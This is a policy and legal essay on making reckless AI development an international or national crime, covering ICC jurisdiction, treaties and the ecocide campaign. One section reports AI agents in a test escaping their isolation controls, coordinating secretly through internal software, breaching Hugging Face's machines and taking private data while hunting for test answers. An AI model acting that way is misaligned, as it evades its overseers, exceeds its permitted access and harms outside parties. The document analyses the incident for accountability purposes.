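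The argument works only if the careful company's release makes the rival stop. That could happen, but it would be hard to prove, and every company in a race could claim to be the careful one. The illustrative offence should therefore state that another person's likely conduct is no defence. Judges could still consider it when sentencing.

The bans would apply regardless of an act's benefits. A company that needed to perform a banned act, for example to help a government develop vaccines, should have to get permission beforehand.

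### A leadership clause for executives

The leadership clause for aggression covers only people who can control or direct a state's actions, so it would exclude almost everyone who works at an AI company. Replacing "state" with "company" would not be enough, because every director on a nine-member board could say that his one vote did not give him control of the company. The looser Nuremberg test, whether someone could "shape or influence" policy, is too broad, because it might include a safety researcher whose report the board read and ignored.

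A clause for AI might read: "A person can commit this crime only if they had the power, in law or in practice, alone or jointly with others, to prevent the act or require effective safeguards, and did not take reasonable steps to use that power."

This would cover a chief executive, directors who voted for a dangerous release, a head of research who could have cancelled it, and a government official who ordered it. It would not cover a director who voted against the release, because he would have used the power he had. Nor would it normally cover an engineer who uploaded the files on instructions, because he would have had no power to stop the release. It would also cover someone who trains and publishes a dangerous model alone, because he has complete control over the decision.

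The clause would not solve the problem of delegation. A chief executive who left all testing decisions to a department might truthfully say that she had the power to stop a reckless test but did not know about it, and she would then be guilty only if she had arranged not to know.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills internally and had reduced their safeguards for the tests. The agents got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and used internal software as an unauthorised message board to coordinate. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines, gained full control of at least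 one and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed the breach on 19 July and disclosed it two days later (OpenAI, 2026).

The agents were looking for answers to help them pass the test, according to Fortune (2026). They reached five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found that other models, applications and software packages were unaffected (Sài Gòn Giải Phóng, *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, 2026, citing NBC News).

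A prosecution under the illustrative offence would probably fail on the harm threshold. An endangerment crime depends on what was likely to happen, so the small amount of actual damage is not the reason. The agents were trying to get test answers, and a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A prosecutor could reply that developers worldwide download software from Hugging Face, and that an agent in control of Hugging Face's machines could have planted malicious code that spread to hospitals and power companies. But that possibility falls far short of a substantial likelihood that 10,000 people would die or a million would lose electricity for a month.

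The attack comes closer to California's $1 billion threshold. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, and an insurance analyst estimated that it cost large American companies more than $5 billion. Malicious code spreading from Hugging Face might have cost as much.

The prosecutor could not rely on the banned acts either. OpenAI first rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity in September, so presumably no test before the July attack had shown that these agents could cause mass harm. The case would be much stronger if OpenAI had run Astra in the same flawed environment after rating it "Critical".

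Knowledge would also be disputed. Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI chose to test models "it knew to be dangerous" in an exploitable environment, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But OpenAI's own technical report showed that it had missed several warning signs (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)), and missing a warning is negligence rather than knowledge. Agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, but the company did not detect the probing at the time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*.

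The complaint also states that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A prosecutor would have to show which of these incidents happened before 11 July, and which executives had heard about them. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI, but a lack of malice would be no defence to a crime of recklessness.

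Lowering the threshold to cover this attack would be a mistake, because it would also turn many ordinary security failures into international crimes. A national offence of testing a model that has strong hacking abilities without effectively isolating it would fit much better. It would need no harm threshold, and it could apply to the managers who designed the test as well as to the company.

California's lawsuit shows how weak the present penalties are. The civil case is against two OpenAI entities and 100 unnamed defendants, and no court has ruled on it. The state wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court found that each of the two named entities committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, though a court could count the violations differently. The state is also asking OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged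 misconduct. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

### One hypothetical release

Suppose a company tests whether its new model helps people make biological weapons. It recruits 40 biology graduates with no experience working with viruses and asks them to make a harmless virus that is about as hard to make as one that could start a pandemic. Fourteen of the 20 who can use the model succeed, compared with one of the 20 who can use only the internet.

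The head of safety reports this to the board and recommends keeping the weights secret. The chief executive argues that a rival is about to release a similar model and that hospitals badly need this one. The directors vote 5 to 2 to release the weights. A year later, nobody is known to have misused them.

The five directors and the chief executive would be guilty. They had the power to stop the release, and they had read the results showing that the model gives expert-level help with a weapon that could kill far more than 10,000 people. The group without the model did so much worse that the defence could not plausibly claim the same help was available online. Because the release is a banned act, the prosecutor would not have to prove how likely an attack was, and the judges would not have to consider the benefit to hospitals or the rival's plans.

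The two directors who voted against the release would not be guilty, and neither would the head of safety or the engineer who uploaded the files. A director who read the report and stayed away from the meeting would probably be guilty, unless he had objected in some other way.

If the company had cancelled the experiment after 14 of the first 15 people using the model succeeded, the rule against wilful blindness would probably lead to the same verdicts. If it had never tested for biological weapons, its leaders would probably escape the international charge and face only the lesser national one.

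## Could a court reach AI developers in states outside the ICC?

Most companies that build frontier models are based in the United States or China, and neither country has joined the ICC. The United States signed the Rome Statute in December 2000 but later withdrew its signature, and China never signed it, as judges of the International Criminal Court (2018) noted in a ruling on Myanmar. The court could still try an American or Chinese executive, because its jurisdiction does not depend only on the nationality of the accused.

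### Four routes to the court

Under Articles 12 and 13 of the Rome Statute, the court can act in four situations:

- the crime took place on a member state's territory, or on a ship or aircraft registered there, whoever committed it;
- the accused is a citizen of a member state, wherever the crime took place;
- a non-party state accepts the court's jurisdiction over a crime on its territory or by its citizens, as Ukraine did before it joined;
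- the UN Security Council refers the situation to the prosecutor, which it can do even if no member state is involved.

Aggression has its own, narrower rules.

The Security Council route is almost useless against AI developers. The Council has referred two situations to the ICC, Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011, and Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria in 2014. Any of the five permanent members can veto a referral, and four of them (the United States, China, Britain and France) have leading AI companies.

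The United States is very unlikely to accept the court's jurisdiction over its own executives, but the victims' country might benefit from accepting it. If a model released in California helped someone kill thousands of people in India, which is also a non-party state, India could file a declaration accepting jurisdiction over crimes on its territory. It is unclear whether such a declaration would work for a crime that members had added by amendment.

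Jurisdiction based on nationality would reach more people than the companies' locations suggest. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and a British chief executive, Mistral is in Paris, and many researchers at American companies are British, Canadian or French citizens. But most of the people who run American and Chinese AI companies are not citizens of member states, so prosecutors would usually have to rely on territorial jurisdiction.

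### A crime that crossed a border

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began an operation that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Bangladesh is a member of the ICC and Myanmar is not. The prosecutor asked the court's judges whether she could investigate, and in September 2018 they agreed that the court could have jurisdiction over deportation.

Deportation means forcing people across an international border, so the crime is incomplete until the victims have crossed. The ICC's judges held that the court has jurisdiction if at least one element of a crime, or part of the crime, takes place in a member state. The Rohingya had crossed into Bangladesh, a member state, so the court had jurisdiction even though the soldiers had stayed in Myanmar.

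In 2019, a second panel of judges at the International Criminal Court applied this test and authorised a full investigation. It reasoned that "conduct" in Article 12 can include consequences that the definition of the crime requires, such as the death in a killing. The investigation can cover any sufficiently connected crime that took place at least partly in Bangladesh or another member state, according to the International Criminal Court's *ICC judges authorise opening of an investigation into the situation in Bangladesh/Myanmar*.

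Victims told the court that soldiers had shot villagers and locked families in burning houses. Under the test, a prosecutor cannot charge those killings as murders because they took place entirely inside Myanmar, but can use them to show why people fled. In November 2024 the prosecutor applied for a warrant against Min Aung Hlaing, the head of Myanmar's military, for deportation and persecution.

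Myanmar declined to take part formally but published its objections. It argued that a treaty cannot bind a state that has not joined it, and warned that the precedent would encourage activists to bring populist causes against other non-party states. An AI crime might well be one of those causes.

Part of the 2018 judges' answer was that the court has legal personality even in relation to non-members, as the UN does, because so many states created it. This argument is weak because Myanmar could recognise that the court exists and still deny its power over Myanmar's generals. A better argument is that part of the crime took place in Bangladesh, so Bangladesh could have tried the case itself, and it gave the court the same power by joining. Trying a general also places no treaty obligation on his government.

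Critics can also object to the court's reading of "conduct", because the soldiers threatened and shot people in Myanmar and it was the victims who crossed the border. But the judges' reading is more sensible than counting only the physical acts of the accused. On that narrower reading, the court could not try a soldier who stood in a non-party state and shot somebody on the other side of the border.

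One of the three judges in 2018, Marc Perrin de Brichambaut, dissented on procedural grounds. According to the news agency UNB, he thought the ruling amounted to an advisory opinion, which the court has no power to give. The 2019 decision largely removed that difficulty, because by then the prosecutor had formally asked to open an investigation.

### A model released in California

Suppose Japan has accepted an AI amendment modelled on the ecocide definition. A company in California releases a model's weights after its own tests show that it gives expert-level help with biological weapons. A terrorist in Osaka downloads the weights and starts an epidemic that kills 20,000 people in Japan.

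If the crime were defined as causing mass death, deaths in Japan would create a clear territorial link, because death would be an element of the crime, just as crossing a border was an element of deportation.

If the crime is creating the danger, the company's leaders commit it when they release the weights. The deaths are evidence of how dangerous the model was, but they are not an element of the crime. The defence would argue that every element took place in California. With an endangerment crime, the prosecutor therefore does not have to prove causation, but she loses her best argument for jurisdiction.

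Ecocide has the same problem. Suppose the mining executive's dam stands in a non-party state, on a river that flows into a member state. If the crime were poisoning the river, the court could try her once the mud crossed the border. Under the 2021 definition of ecocide, her lawyers could argue that no element of the crime had occurred in the member state.

A prosecutor could reply that people in Japan were in danger, so part of the crime took place there. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in December 2000, in the case of Fredrick Töben, who had denied the Holocaust on a website run from Australia. The court held that German law applied because the offence covered material capable of disturbing the public peace, and the peace at risk was Germany's. In 2014 the same court refused to apply German law to a man who had uploaded Nazi symbols to YouTube from the Czech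 Republic. The definition of that offence did not mention a danger to the peace, so the judges found that no part of the offence had taken place in Germany.

These rulings do not bind the ICC, but they suggest that drafters should include the danger in the definition of the crime. The general part of the draft AI offence already does this by requiring a substantial likelihood of mass harm. The list of banned acts is more like the YouTube case, because prosecutors would not have to prove how likely the harm was. The list could require that the act exposed people in another country to the danger.

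Such a clause would give the court power over nearly every frontier developer, since a model that could start a pandemic endangers people everywhere. Non-party states would certainly object, with some justification. Putting the rule in Article 12 instead would be harder still. The Assembly of States Parties' 2025 working group reported that changes to jurisdiction are generally understood to fall outside the easier procedure for amending the crimes. On that understanding, the change would need acceptance by seven-eighths of the members.

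A more modest solution would be to add a second version of the offence that required mass harm to have happened. Prosecutors could charge it when the victims were in a member state and the developer was not, but they would have to prove that the developer caused the harm.

### Users, data centres and staff

Prosecutors could sometimes rely on where a company offers a model rather than on the danger it creates. If a company offers an unsafe model directly to users in France, part of that act takes place in France. This is probably the strongest territorial link for a model that stays on the company's own servers. A company could avoid it by blocking users in every country that had accepted the crime, but it would lose a great deal of money if those countries included Japan, Germany and Britain. A company that releases a model's weights cannot control where people use them.

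A data centre in an ICC member state can give the court jurisdiction over crimes committed in training or testing. If a Californian company runs a reckless test on servers in Norway, which is a member, the test takes place at least partly in Norway. But a company could avoid this jurisdiction fairly easily by moving risky work to servers in a non-member state.

Where staff act could also matter. If an engineer in the company's Paris office uploaded the weights, the release would have happened in France, even if the engineer had no power to stop it and was therefore innocent. The outcome is less clear if a director joined a board meeting by video from London and voted for the release. The ICC can hold people who commit a crime together responsible for one another's contributions, so a prosecutor might use that vote to reach the directors in California, but judges would probably want a stronger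 connection.

### What happens when states reject the amendment

Under Article 121(5), the court may not try a crime added by amendment if it was committed on the territory of a member state that has not accepted the amendment, or by that state's citizens. If Japan rejected the AI amendment, the epidemic in Osaka would give the court no jurisdiction over the Californian executives.

Lawyers disagree about how this rule affects non-party states. Global Voices summarises it as protecting all states that do not accept the amendment, but Article 121(5) mentions only states parties. Read literally, it leaves Americans subject to the ordinary rules in Article 12, like the American executive who poisoned a river in Vanuatu. The rules on aggression support this reading because they expressly exempt non-parties, which would have been unnecessary if Article 121(5) already protected them.

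Under the literal reading, the United States could protect its executives from ICC prosecution for the new crime by joining the court and then rejecting the amendment, but not by staying out. This is an odd result, but defenders of the reading can reply that members get this protection in return for accepting the rest of the Statute, and that an American who commits a crime in Japan is subject to Japanese law anyway.

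States have already chosen the other reading at least once. In 2010, the Kampala conference extended the war crime of using poison or expanding bullets to civil wars. The resolution recorded states' understanding that non-party states would have the same protection as members that had not accepted the change. This understanding is in the resolution's preamble, not in the treaty. But states adopted the resolution by consensus, and the 2025 working group noted that a consensus decision can count as an agreement on how to interpret a treaty.

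The table shows whether the court could try an AI crime under each reading, assuming that Britain and Japan are members and the United States is not.

| Who commits the crime, and where | Literal reading | Non-party states protected too |
|---|---|---|
| An American, partly in California and partly in Japan, which has accepted the amendment | Yes | No |
| The same American, if Japan has not accepted | No | No |
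| A British citizen in California, if Britain has accepted | Yes | No |
| A British citizen in London, if Britain has accepted | Yes | Yes |
| A British citizen in London, if Britain has not accepted | No | No |

The third row matters because Article 121(5) protects a state's territory as well as its citizens. If negotiators repeated the 2010 wording for an AI crime, they would exempt everything done in Silicon Valley, including by foreigners. The fourth row is also doubtful in practice, since Britain and France led the push to limit the court's power over aggression.

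If people can download a model worldwide, part of the crime arguably takes place in every member state, including those that have rejected the amendment. A defence lawyer could then argue that a single state's rejection blocks the whole case. Judges could avoid this by trying only the part of the crime that happened in states that had accepted the amendment, but the drafters should say so in its text.

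### The American campaign against the territorial rule

The United States wants the court to have jurisdiction only over citizens of member states, according to the Reuters report *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026). The court could then no longer prosecute citizens of non-member states for crimes committed on members' territory, which would put American and Chinese AI executives out of its reach. The change would also end the cases against Vladimir Putin and Benjamin Netanyahu.

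The first Trump administration sanctioned the court's then prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and one of her colleagues in 2020, and President Biden lifted those sanctions in 2021. The current round began with an executive order in February 2025 and at first also targeted individuals. In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a campaign to dismantle the court. On 9 October the Treasury put the court itself on its sanctions list, which freezes assets under American control and restricts dealings with Americans. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports four licences: a temporary one for routine payments, and others for information technology, pensions and detainees. The State Department said the temporary licence would give members time to make progress on American concerns. ETV Bharat's *US Hits International Criminal Court With Sweeping Sanctions* (2026)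 quotes Rubio as saying that the court would end its threats "or we will end the ICC".

The sanctions also affect companies outside the United States, because a foreign bank that deals with the court risks losing access to the American banking system, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026). Human Rights Watch is suing to overturn the sanctions, as are three of the court's judges. Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026) reports that the court has replaced Microsoft's products with open-source software, and that a project providing medical care to victims fell more than a year behind because a partner pulled out.

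An American scientist who analysed a model for the court might risk a penalty at home. Such penalties would hamper an AI case more than most, because the prosecutor would need records from the company that built the model and specialists to examine it, and many of those companies and specialists are American.

Members have not agreed to Washington's demands. Diplomats told Reuters that nobody had made a concrete proposal to amend the Statute and that members were unlikely to give blanket immunity to citizens of non-party states. One idea is to exempt soldiers on international missions, which would not protect AI executives. Infokava gives December 2027 as the earliest date for a vote on any amendment.

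Opposition to the court extends beyond the United States. Human Rights Watch reports that, after a summit in November 2026, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States declared that the ICC and similar bodies should not "abuse their jurisdiction". The United States and China, which have the most frontier developers, therefore agree on jurisdiction, the issue that would matter most in an AI case.

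The ICC had 125 members at the end of November 2026, and seven of them had begun the year-long process of leaving, according to The Straits Times' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026). Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali notified the UN in June, and Chad, Venezuela, Nauru and Tajikistan followed. If all seven leave and no state joins, the court will have 118 members by late November 2027. Chad announced its decision four days after an American official asked it to reconsider its membership, according to Daily Sabah's *Int'l Criminal Court feels Trump's squeeze as more states exit*. Governments can cancel a withdrawal after announcing it, as Hungary did (Human Rights Watch's *Sahel Countries’ Withdrawal From ICC Betrays Victims* (2026)).

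None of the seven states is home to a frontier developer, so their departure would remove few potential defendants, but it would shrink the territory over which the court has jurisdiction. A government could also use withdrawal to protect an AI company. *Tajikistan notifies withdrawal of ICC* (Libnanews, 2026) explains that under Article 127, a departing state must still cooperate with investigations that began while it was a member. It has no duty to cooperate with later ones, so a government could give notice and wait a year for its withdrawal to take effect before its leading company released a risky model.

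Even a valid warrant might not lead to an arrest. A 2002 American law largely forbids American courts and agencies from cooperating with the ICC. In the following years, the United States also persuaded about a hundred countries, many of them ICC members, to promise not to hand over Americans to the court.

### Trying developers in national courts

A country does not need the ICC's permission to prosecute a foreign developer. French courts, for example, treat an offence as committed in France if one of its constituent facts took place there, a test much like the one in the Myanmar case. French law also covers many serious offences against French citizens abroad. A national parliament could create an AI crime that expressly applied to anyone who endangered people in its territory and that punished companies as well as executives.

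National prosecutions have reached foreign executives. In January 2017 the FBI arrested Oliver Schmidt, a German manager at Volkswagen, at Miami airport on his way home from a holiday. A judge sentenced him to seven years in prison for his part in cheating on diesel emissions tests. In 2018 American prosecutors also charged Martin Winterkorn, the company's former chief executive, but he stayed in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens outside the EU.

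An American AI executive charged in France could avoid arrest by staying in the United States. Extradition treaties usually require the conduct to be a serious crime in both countries, so the United States would not hand her over for something its own law allowed. An American law like the Sanders and Casar bill would remove that obstacle, but American prosecutors could then try her themselves. China does not extradite its own citizens.

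Staying at home would still be a burden for someone who runs a global business. The charge might also frighten investors and customers, and a French court could fine the company's local subsidiary if it had taken part. The main drawback is that each country would define the crime itself, so a developer might face dozens of different standards, and a prosecutor with political motives might choose the vaguest.

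### A duty to prosecute or extradite

A treaty could require many countries to outlaw the same act and deny suspects a refuge. Treaties against aircraft hijacking and torture already do this. Each member must make the act a crime under its own law, and must extradite any suspect found in its territory or submit the case to its own prosecutors. The United States and China have joined both treaties.

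A treaty duty to prosecute or extradite suspects can lead to a conviction. Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad, lived in Senegal for more than twenty years without standing trial. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Senegal, as a party to the torture convention, had to prosecute him without further delay if it did not extradite him. A special court in Senegal convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to life in prison.

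The closest precedent for an AI crime is the 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. Its members must punish anyone who intentionally handles nuclear material without lawful authority in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, death or serious injury. A 2005 amendment added substantial damage to the environment to the list of harms. The United States and China are both members, so they have already agreed to punish private people for creating a danger, and to prosecute or extradite them.

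An AI treaty along these lines would have two advantages over an ICC amendment. It would not need the votes of 84 states that disagree about much of the court's other work, and it would not depend on an institution under American sanctions.

A treaty against creating catastrophic AI risk would be much less effective if the United States and China did not join, but member states could still prosecute American and Chinese citizens who travelled abroad. The United States would find it awkward to object, because it has prosecuted a foreigner in a similar way. In 1987 American agents lured Fawaz Yunis, a Lebanese man who had hijacked a Jordanian airliner, onto a yacht in the Mediterranean and took him to Washington for trial. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, although Lebanon had not joined the treaty against hostage-taking. Some of the passengers were American, which strengthened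 the claim to jurisdiction, but an AI catastrophe would usually have victims in the prosecuting country too.

Even if the United States and China joined, the treaty could not force them to punish anybody. A state that refuses extradition only has to submit the case to its prosecutors, who can decide in good faith that the evidence is too weak. The words "without lawful authority" are another weakness, because they would exempt a developer whose government had approved a dangerous release. The treaty would therefore have to set minimum safety rules that no government could waive.

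## How did the Stop Ecocide campaign advance its crime, and could an AI campaign do the same?

Polly Higgins, a Scottish barrister, began campaigning for a crime of ecocide around 2009, and fifteen years later three governments proposed one at the ICC. Stop Ecocide, the campaign she co-founded, is small and cheap to run, which should encourage anyone who wants a similar crime for AI. But it has changed political debate much more than the law.

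### How new norms spread

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink explain how governments come to accept new norms, meaning shared standards of proper behaviour. A few committed people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, start by persuading individual governments. Once a critical mass of states has adopted the norm, others follow with much less persuasion, because their leaders want approval and fear looking like outcasts. Eventually people stop arguing about the norm, just as hardly anyone now debates whether women should vote.

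Campaigns can progress unevenly, as the one for women's suffrage did. Campaigners took 82 years, from the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848 until 1930, to win the vote for women in twenty countries. Another 48 or so countries adopted women's suffrage in the next twenty years.

Finnemore and Sikkink found that this tipping point rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted a norm. It also matters whether these include the "critical" states, without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose, such as the countries that make the weapon a treaty would ban. About sixty states supported a ban on land mines by May 1997. France and Britain, which both produced mines, decided to support it in the middle of that year, and more than 120 states signed the treaty in December, although the United States refused.

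The two authors call these hypotheses tentative and admit that nobody has explained why tipping happens. They also drew mostly on campaigns that succeeded, though they mention the temperance movement, which failed. Their theory is therefore better for judging how far a campaign has progressed than for predicting whether it will succeed.

By their measure, ecocide is still at the first stage. A third of the ICC's members would be 42 states, but only six are known to have backed the amendment itself.

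### From one barrister to three governments

Higgins practised corporate and employment law in London. She later said that during a long case at the Court of Appeal she thought the earth needed a good lawyer. In 2010 she published a book, *Eradicating Ecocide*, and lobbied the International Law Commission, which had dropped its own environmental crime in the 1990s. The Commission did not take up her proposal.

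In 2017 Higgins and Jojo Mehta set up a non-profit British company, now called Stop Ecocide International, to campaign for ecocide to become a crime at the ICC. Higgins died of cancer in April 2019, aged 50, and Mehta has led the campaign since.

Turning to the ICC was probably the campaign's best decision. The Commission's members are independent experts who choose their own subjects, but any ICC member state can propose an amendment, so the campaign needed only one willing government to start the process.

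The Stop Ecocide campaign found a state ally in Vanuatu. PILPG's *ASP21 Side Event* (2022), a conference report by a group of international lawyers, describes how Vanuatu is losing land to the sea, its coral is dying and cyclones have killed people there. On 3 December 2019 its ambassador, John Licht, told the Assembly of States Parties that criminalising ecocide was a "radical idea" that "merits serious discussion" (Stop Ecocide International's *Vanuatu calls for international criminal court to seriously consider recognising crime* (2019)). Shortly before the speech, Licht had moderated an event on prosecuting ecocide that his government co-hosted with the campaign's company, according to Bakkum's *ASP18 Side Event* (2019). The Maldives made a similar call at the same session.

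The campaign had registered a Dutch charity, the Stop Ecocide Foundation, five days before Licht spoke. In late 2020 the foundation convened its panel of lawyers at the request of members of parliament from Sweden's governing parties, according to the Promise Institute, a human rights centre at the University of California, Los Angeles. The institute's director was one of the panel's deputy chairs.

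The panel's core definition is 29 words long, so newspapers could print it in full. Finnemore and Sikkink report that norms tend to do better when they are clear and specific, or when they resemble norms people already accept. Campaigners against female genital mutilation, for example, made little headway while people called the practice circumcision. Stop Ecocide linked ecocide to established crimes by pointing out in its announcement, *Top international lawyers unveil definition of "ecocide"* (2021), that the panel had begun work 75 years after lawyers first used the terms "genocide" and "crimes against humanity" at Nuremberg.

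The ICC also gave the campaign a platform, because accredited campaign groups can address its Assembly. In Stop Ecocide Foundation's *Statement to the 20th Assembly of States Parties* (2021), Mehta said that parliaments or governments in at least 17 member states had discussed criminalising ecocide. She also cited support from the Pope and from a network of investors managing over $59 trillion. The Belgian parliament had just urged its government to propose the crime at the ICC, but Belgium was not among the three states that proposed it in 2024. This shows that passing a resolution is much easier than sponsoring an amendment.

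### A small budget and a flattering poll

The Stop Ecocide Foundation's income was €352,535 in 2024, down from €414,816 in 2023, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Charities gave about 61% of the 2024 total, individuals about 38% and businesses less than 1%. An accountant compiled the figures from the foundation's own records but did not audit them, and they may leave out money that the British company raised itself. Even so, this is a very small sum for a campaign to amend a treaty with 125 members.

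The campaign often cites a poll by the research company Ipsos, which it headlined as showing that 72% of people believe ecocide should be a crime. Ipsos' *Majority across the G20 are worried about the state of nature* (2024) explains that the company surveyed 1,000 adults online in each of 18 G20 countries in March and April 2024 and averaged the national results, so Australia counted as much as India. Two environmental groups, Earth4All and the Global Commons Alliance, commissioned the survey, and the Stop Ecocide Foundation says it was invited to submit the ecocide question.

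Ipsos asked whether it should be a crime for senior officials or the heads of large companies to approve something they know will probably harm nature and the climate, if the harm would be widespread, long-lasting or irreversible. The question captures the endangerment idea well, because the crime it describes does not require any damage to have happened. But it did not require the likely harm to be severe, and it did not mention prison, the international court or a project's possible benefits. Support would probably have been lower if the question had described a dam supplying a million homes. Online panels also miss the many people in India and Indonesia who lack internet access. The poll is good evidence that the idea sounds right to people, but weak evidence that they would support the 2021 definition.

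### What the campaign changed

Mehta told The Brussels Times that the effort to criminalise ecocide had "progressed at rocket speed". That fairly describes the publicity. Undark's *Legal Experts Settle on Definition for 'Ecocide'* (2021) noted that Pope Francis and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, had begun using the word. The definition has become a standard reference for governments drafting laws, according to ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Ecocide Question*.

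The campaign's effect on the law is harder to isolate. In its annual report, the foundation claims it was "instrumental" in eight developments during 2024. Only one, the EU directive, changed the law. Two were bills that had just reached a parliament. The other five were a motion in a Peruvian parliamentary committee, the Democratic Republic of the Congo's endorsement, two recommendations at UN meetings, and the proposal to amend the Rome Statute, on which no state has yet voted.

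The report also says that the directive's text "closely aligned" with the panel's definition. This overstates the resemblance, because the directive's most serious offences require actual damage.

| Development | The campaign's part | Did the law change? |
|---|---|---|
| Vanuatu's speech, 2019 | Co-hosted an event with Vanuatu | No |
| Panel's definition, 2021 | Commissioned it | No |
| EU directive, 2024 | Lobbied, while allied lawyers edited drafts | Yes, but the crime differs from the panel's |
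| Belgium's ecocide law, 2024 | Supplied the text of the original bill | Yes, in a much narrower form |
| ICC proposal, 2024 | Supplied the definition | Not yet |
| Mauritius's law, 2026 | Supplied the definition | Yes |
| Ukraine's investigations since 2022 | None apparent | No, the law dates from 2001 |

Stop Ecocide International's *For governments and diplomats* counts 17 ecocide laws worldwide. Ten are probably laws that Vietnam and the former Soviet republics passed before the campaign began, so the campaign could have influenced at most seven.

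Vanuatu might well have proposed the crime without the campaign, since it also led the effort to obtain the International Court of Justice's opinion on climate change. But it would have needed a text, and the campaign's clearest achievement was to have one ready, backed by well-known lawyers, when a government wanted it.

### Who chose the drafters?

An advocacy foundation picked the people who wrote the definition of ecocide. Its stated purpose was to get the ICC to adopt the crime, according to JURIST's *Legal experts present definition of ecocide for adoption by ICC* (2021). The campaign's website lists one panel member, the Chilean lawyer Rodrigo Lledó, as its Americas director, though he may not have held that post while the panel was working. Winter describes the panel as working under the campaign's auspices and calls for "a new architect" in the title of his article.

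According to the announcement of a June 2026 BISA conference session, *The Politics of Ecocide after the Rome Statute* (2026), states and social movements are trying to criminalise ecocide before anyone has agreed on its meaning and purpose.

The suspicion of bias is reasonable, but the panel rejected the strict liability that Higgins had favoured and added a weighing test that many environmentalists dislike. Private initiative is also not unusual in this field. Finnemore and Sikkink trace the rules protecting wounded soldiers largely to Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who helped found what became the Red Cross.

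The more practical problem is that no sceptical government tested the text before Vanuatu filed it. An AI campaign should include likely opponents among its drafters, such as a defence lawyer, an engineer from a frontier company and officials from countries that hope to build their own models. Ideally, a university or a group of governments would choose the drafters.

### What an AI campaign would lack

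An AI campaign could easily copy Stop Ecocide's drafting panel, but the rest of the campaign would be harder to copy. MIRI alone spends several million dollars a year, many times the Stop Ecocide Foundation's income, so six months' work by a dozen lawyers is affordable.

The name "ecocide" conveys both the wrong and how serious its supporters think it is. Words such as "superintelligence" name a technology rather than a wrong. "Postericide" needs explaining, and "omnicide" suggests that the offender wants everyone dead. A plain phrase such as "reckless release" might work better for an AI campaign because it describes something a person decides to do.

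No country can yet show damage from AI as Vanuatu can show damage to its coastline. Costa Rica might be the best candidate to sponsor an AI crime. In 2022 it declared a national emergency after criminals crippled government computer systems, though not with AI. It belongs to the ICC and co-sponsored the 2025 proposal on aggression. In 2023 it hosted a regional conference that called for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

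Support from other countries would not make up for the absence of critical states. Every country that gave up land mines reduced the number of mines, whatever the United States did. If 190 countries outlawed reckless AI development but the United States and China did not, most of the danger would remain.

The ecocide campaign could draw on agreed climate science, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had been assessing the evidence for three decades by the time Licht spoke. Governments have begun something similar for AI. The first International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, appeared in January 2025, and the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI later that year. But the report found that experts disagree widely about whether people could lose control of AI systems. An AI campaign would do better to start with models that help people make biological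 weapons, because researchers can measure that help in experiments.

Finnemore and Sikkink cite research finding that norms spread most readily when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to effect is short. Photographs of people maimed by landmines helped spread the norm against those weapons. Ecocide fits this pattern less well, especially where climate change is concerned, but campaigners can at least show dead rivers and burning forests. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and a photograph of a server would not move many voters. A disaster would probably do more for an AI crime than any campaign, but supporters want the law in order to prevent one.

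AI companies can spend far more on politics than the ecocide campaign can. In August 2025, investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new American political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. But some AI executives say publicly that their own technology is dangerous, which oil executives rarely did.

### The letter and the accord

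Some people in the AI industry now want to slow down. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. AI company staff have also signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Neither the essay's three steps nor the letter includes creating an international crime.

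The letter could still help a campaign for one. Finnemore and Sikkink stress that professions teach their members what to value, as medicine does with doctors. If engineers came to regard a reckless release as a breach of professional duty, some would refuse to take part or report it. Prosecutors would need such witnesses because the company would hold the crucial test results.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and creates no national or international crime.

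In the short term the accord will probably make an AI crime less likely, because the American government can say that it has already dealt with the problem. But six companies have now signed promises that outsiders can check, which gives campaigners something new to use. Much of campaigners' work, as Finnemore and Sikkink describe it, is pointing out the gap between what leaders say and what they do.
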